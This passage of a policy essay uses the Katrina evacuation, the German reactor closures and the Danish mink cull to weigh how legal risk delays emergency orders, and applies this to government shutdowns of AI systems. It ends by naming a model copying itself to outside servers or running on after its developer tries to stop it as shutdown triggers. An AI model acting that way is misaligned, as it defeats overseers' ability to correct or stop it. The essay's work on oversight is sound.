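The evidence from Hurricane Katrina is better, because a newspaper reported the mayor's hesitation before anyone knew how bad the disaster would be. At noon on Saturday, August 27, Mayor Ray Nagin told reporters that he needed to consult city lawyers about his options, according to the historian Brinkley (2006). At 5 p.m. he called for a voluntary evacuation. The next morning's *Times-Picayune* reported that he was hesitant to make it mandatory because the city might be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. Overlawyered, a blog that campaigns against excessive litigation, reprinted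 the passage in *Liability fears delayed evacuation order* (2005), but the newspaper was not writing to make that case.

Nagin issued the mandatory evacuation order on Sunday morning, and the storm came ashore early on Monday. The House committee that investigated the disaster concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but did not issue it until 19 hours before. More than 70,000 people stayed in the city. The committee thought an earlier order could have saved lives.

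The order came 37 hours after the warning, and fear of hotel owners' claims could plausibly explain part of that time. Brinkley lists this fear among Nagin's chief concerns, although he may have relied on the same newspaper report. JURIST's *Mayor orders New Orleans evacuated ahead of hurricane hit* (2005) reports that the order exempted the essential staff and guests of operating hotels. The exemption could reflect a concern about liability, but Nagin may also have included it because many tourists had no way to leave.

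Other explanations are at least as plausible. The House committee found that many officials in the region made an effort to avoid the word "mandatory", and nobody could give its investigators a consistent definition of it. Neighboring Jefferson Parish also failed to order a timely mandatory evacuation. New Orleans had no adequate plan for moving people without cars, which may have made an order look futile.

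Nagin already had the power to order an evacuation, because the state had delegated it to local leaders, as the city's emergency plan recognized. The hotels would also have had weak claims. Closing them for a few days as a hurricane approached would probably have met the test of public necessity, and even without that defense, the loss would have been small under the Penn Central test. If fear of liability did delay the order, the cause was uncertainty about the law more than the law itself. A short legal memo written before hurricane season might have resolved that uncertainty.

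The delay did not prevent lawsuits. Plaintiffs later sued the city and Nagin personally, alleging among other things that the evacuation was inadequate. Voters re-elected Nagin in May 2006.

### The German reactors

The risk of legal challenge did not, however, stop German officials from acting after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In March 2011, days after the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to take the country's oldest reactors offline for three months. On March 18 the environment ministry of the state of Hesse ordered the power company RWE to shut its two Biblis reactors immediately, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. Officials had not waited for independent advice on whether the plants were safe, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

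RWE sued in April 2011. In early 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the closure was illegal because the state had not properly consulted RWE first, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*. The court also found that the ministry had no legal grounds for the order. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the result that December. Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* describes both rulings.

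The companies then asked for a great deal of money. RWE claimed €235 million, EnBW €261 million and E.ON €380 million, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*, which makes €876 million in all. But a court in Bonn dismissed EnBW's claim in 2016. The company had doubted the order's legality in a press release in April 2011 and announced in the same release that it would not go to court. E.ON lost too, so €641 million of the claims failed. RWE, which had challenged the order at once, stood a fair chance of a settlement, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. (In 2021 the government agreed to pay the nuclear companies about €2.4 billion over the permanent phase-out, which was a separate measure.)

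The political cost was small. Merkel won a third federal election in September 2013, some months after the first ruling against Hesse.

In the German case, the prospect of litigation did not stop officials from closing reactors owned by some of the country's largest companies, though this does not show that they knew the order was unlawful. Ministers probably feared the voters more than the courts, because public alarm after Fukushima was intense and Baden-Württemberg, which had reactors of its own, was due to hold a state election within days.

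### The Danish mink

Denmark's government made a bigger legal mistake in 2020, when it decided to kill all of the country's 15 to 17 million mink without the legal power to order this. Scientists had found a coronavirus variant in farmed mink that might have made future vaccines less effective. On the evening of November 3, a committee of ministers chaired by Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen decided on the cull and agreed to pay farmers a bonus for doing it quickly. *Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen* (Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard, 2022), a legal opinion on her responsibility, describes the meeting. Frederiksen announced the decision the next day.

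The food minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned on November 18. In late December parliament passed a law authorizing the cull, and the next month it approved nearly 19 billion kroner (about $2.7 billion) for the farmers, The Independent reported. By the summer of 2022 the state had paid a total of more than 5 billion kroner to about 1,000 of them, according to Courthouse News.

A commission of inquiry found that summer that the order broke the law and that Frederiksen's remarks in announcing it had been "grossly misleading", though not intentionally (BBC's *Danish mink cull*). It was harsher on senior civil servants and recommended disciplinary action against ten of them, concluding that they could be punished for failing to tell her the government lacked authority. Frederiksen accepted responsibility for the speed of the process. She cited the time pressure but agreed that a legal basis should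 have been in place, according to The Local (2022). One of her allies in parliament forced an early election over the affair, and she remained prime minister afterwards.

If Frederiksen did not know the order was illegal, fear of a legal challenge could not have stopped her. The civil servants had more reason to worry, but their warnings did not reach her in time. So the case is evidence that officials under pressure can fail to check the law, but only weak evidence that leaders will knowingly ignore the law.

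Payment seems to have made the cull faster. The government planned from the start to reward farmers who acted quickly, and a farmer who expects money has less reason to resist. But because the farmers cooperated, most of the animals were dead before anyone could correct the mistake, and a model's weights could likewise be deleted before anyone corrects an error.

These four cases can't show how often fear of legal challenge delays officials, because people remember them for what went wrong. An official who drops a plan after talking to a lawyer leaves almost no record. The cases do suggest that legal risk matters less when the public is demanding action. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which rested on disputed authority, fits that pattern.

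### Missing powers in 2026

Research from 2026 suggests that officials who want to stop an AI system will often lack clear authority to do so, which is a more basic problem than fear of legal challenge.

In a Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully cut a runaway AI system's power fast enough. They expect legal obstacles to matter most in a medium-sized emergency. Officials might quickly disregard the law if an AI system threatened civilization, but they would be more likely to look for a legal route if it had broken into a few hundred organizations from a known building. The realistic route would be a court order requiring an unwilling data-center operator to shut down, and getting one would take time.

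That prediction is reasonable, but it comes from a scenario and nobody has tested it. Germany and Denmark fit it fairly well, but New Orleans does not, because its mayor apparently still worried about hotels when forecasters were warning of a catastrophe.

The white paper also warns that a developer may refuse to stop its own model because of commercial or legal concerns. Its customers might sue if it cut them off without a government order. Debates about officials tend to miss this possibility, in which the most important hesitation would happen inside a company, before any official had to decide.

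*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides the only large dataset. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, took 1,400 reports from a public database of AI-related harm and kept the 1,213 in which the AI system was central. Two AI models from competing companies classified each incident separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules written in advance.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80 percent. Perez then asked what could have stopped it:

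| Incidents in which nothing stopped the system | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 | 35% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 52% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 | 13% |
| Total | 972 | 100% |

Hesitation by officials could explain only some of the 340 cases in the top row, because many of the people who could have acted worked for companies. The study did not record why they failed to act. A lack of authority was the more common problem.

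The finding about authority applies much less to the systems that would prompt a data-center shutdown. Perez counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps with little human supervision. Among agentic systems for which a stop was possible but missing, the gap was legal in only 5 of 35 cases (14 percent). For physical harm, it was legal in 20 percent. The high overall figure comes largely from deepfakes and similar content, which Perez classified as a legal problem. Someone who thought the cases lacked reliable screening technology would classify many of them differently. The database also contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did harm.

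Government agencies were responsible for 58 of the 241 cases in which a system was successfully stopped, and courts for 41. In 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. It had an established power to ground aircraft, and used it even though the order was very costly for Boeing and the airlines.

Few AI laws give anyone a comparable power. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding rules on stopping AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but no public authority can use the stop function that the Act requires in high-risk systems. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people.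 Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular body is responsible for it. With dozens of agency heads sharing the power, each could easily assume that another will use it.

### Which remedy addresses which fear?

Legislators could reduce each fear, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Fear | Most useful remedy | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
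| Paying damages personally | Immunity, or indemnity (a promise that the government will pay instead) | Discipline and the strain of litigation |
| A large public bill | A payment formula and a source of money, set in advance | Careless orders, if the agency pays nothing |
| An injunction | Clear authority and a prompt hearing | An order that goes beyond the statute |
| Political blame | Triggers agreed before the emergency | Voters who disagree with the decision |

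Further indemnity would do little for federal officials, who already have strong protection, but it would help private operators more. A colocation company that cuts power to a tenant at the government's request may be sued by that tenant, and it has no qualified immunity. A shutdown law could protect the company as the Defense Production Act does, and also cover companies that voluntarily stop a model after an official warning.

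Rules on who pays an award would help most where a single award could damage a budget. A state could promise to cover a county's liability for a shutdown that the state had requested. Federal agencies are more likely to act too readily than too cautiously, because the Treasury's money may seem free to them. Congress could make the agency pay a small share, such as the first $1 million. That would be too little to stop an official from protecting hospitals, but the agency would still have to explain the expense to its budget office.

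Clear authority is probably the most valuable of these remedies, since it reduces the risk of an injunction and makes clear whose job it is to act. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly provide it. But the mayor of New Orleans already had the power he needed and still did not issue a prompt order. Officials also need to know beforehand what their powers are and whether using them could cost the government money.

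Fear of political blame is the hardest to deal with, because it can push officials in either direction. It probably encouraged the German government to act quickly, and it can make others wait until they are certain. Before Katrina, Alabama responded sensibly to criticism for ordering evacuations that proved unnecessary. State officials encouraged counties to draw smaller evacuation zones and practiced reversing traffic on the main roads faster. A similar approach for AI would be to shut down one row of servers instead of a whole building, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

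Under New Orleans' 2006 plan, a Category 2 hurricane would be enough to trigger a mandatory evacuation order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Orleans Has a Plan for Next Time*. A mayor who follows such a fixed rule can defend the decision even if the storm turns away. A trigger for an AI shutdown would be harder to write, because there is no agreed scale for how dangerous a model's behavior is. It could still be based on events that investigators can check quickly, such as a model copying itself to outside servers or continuing to run after its developer has tried to stop it.
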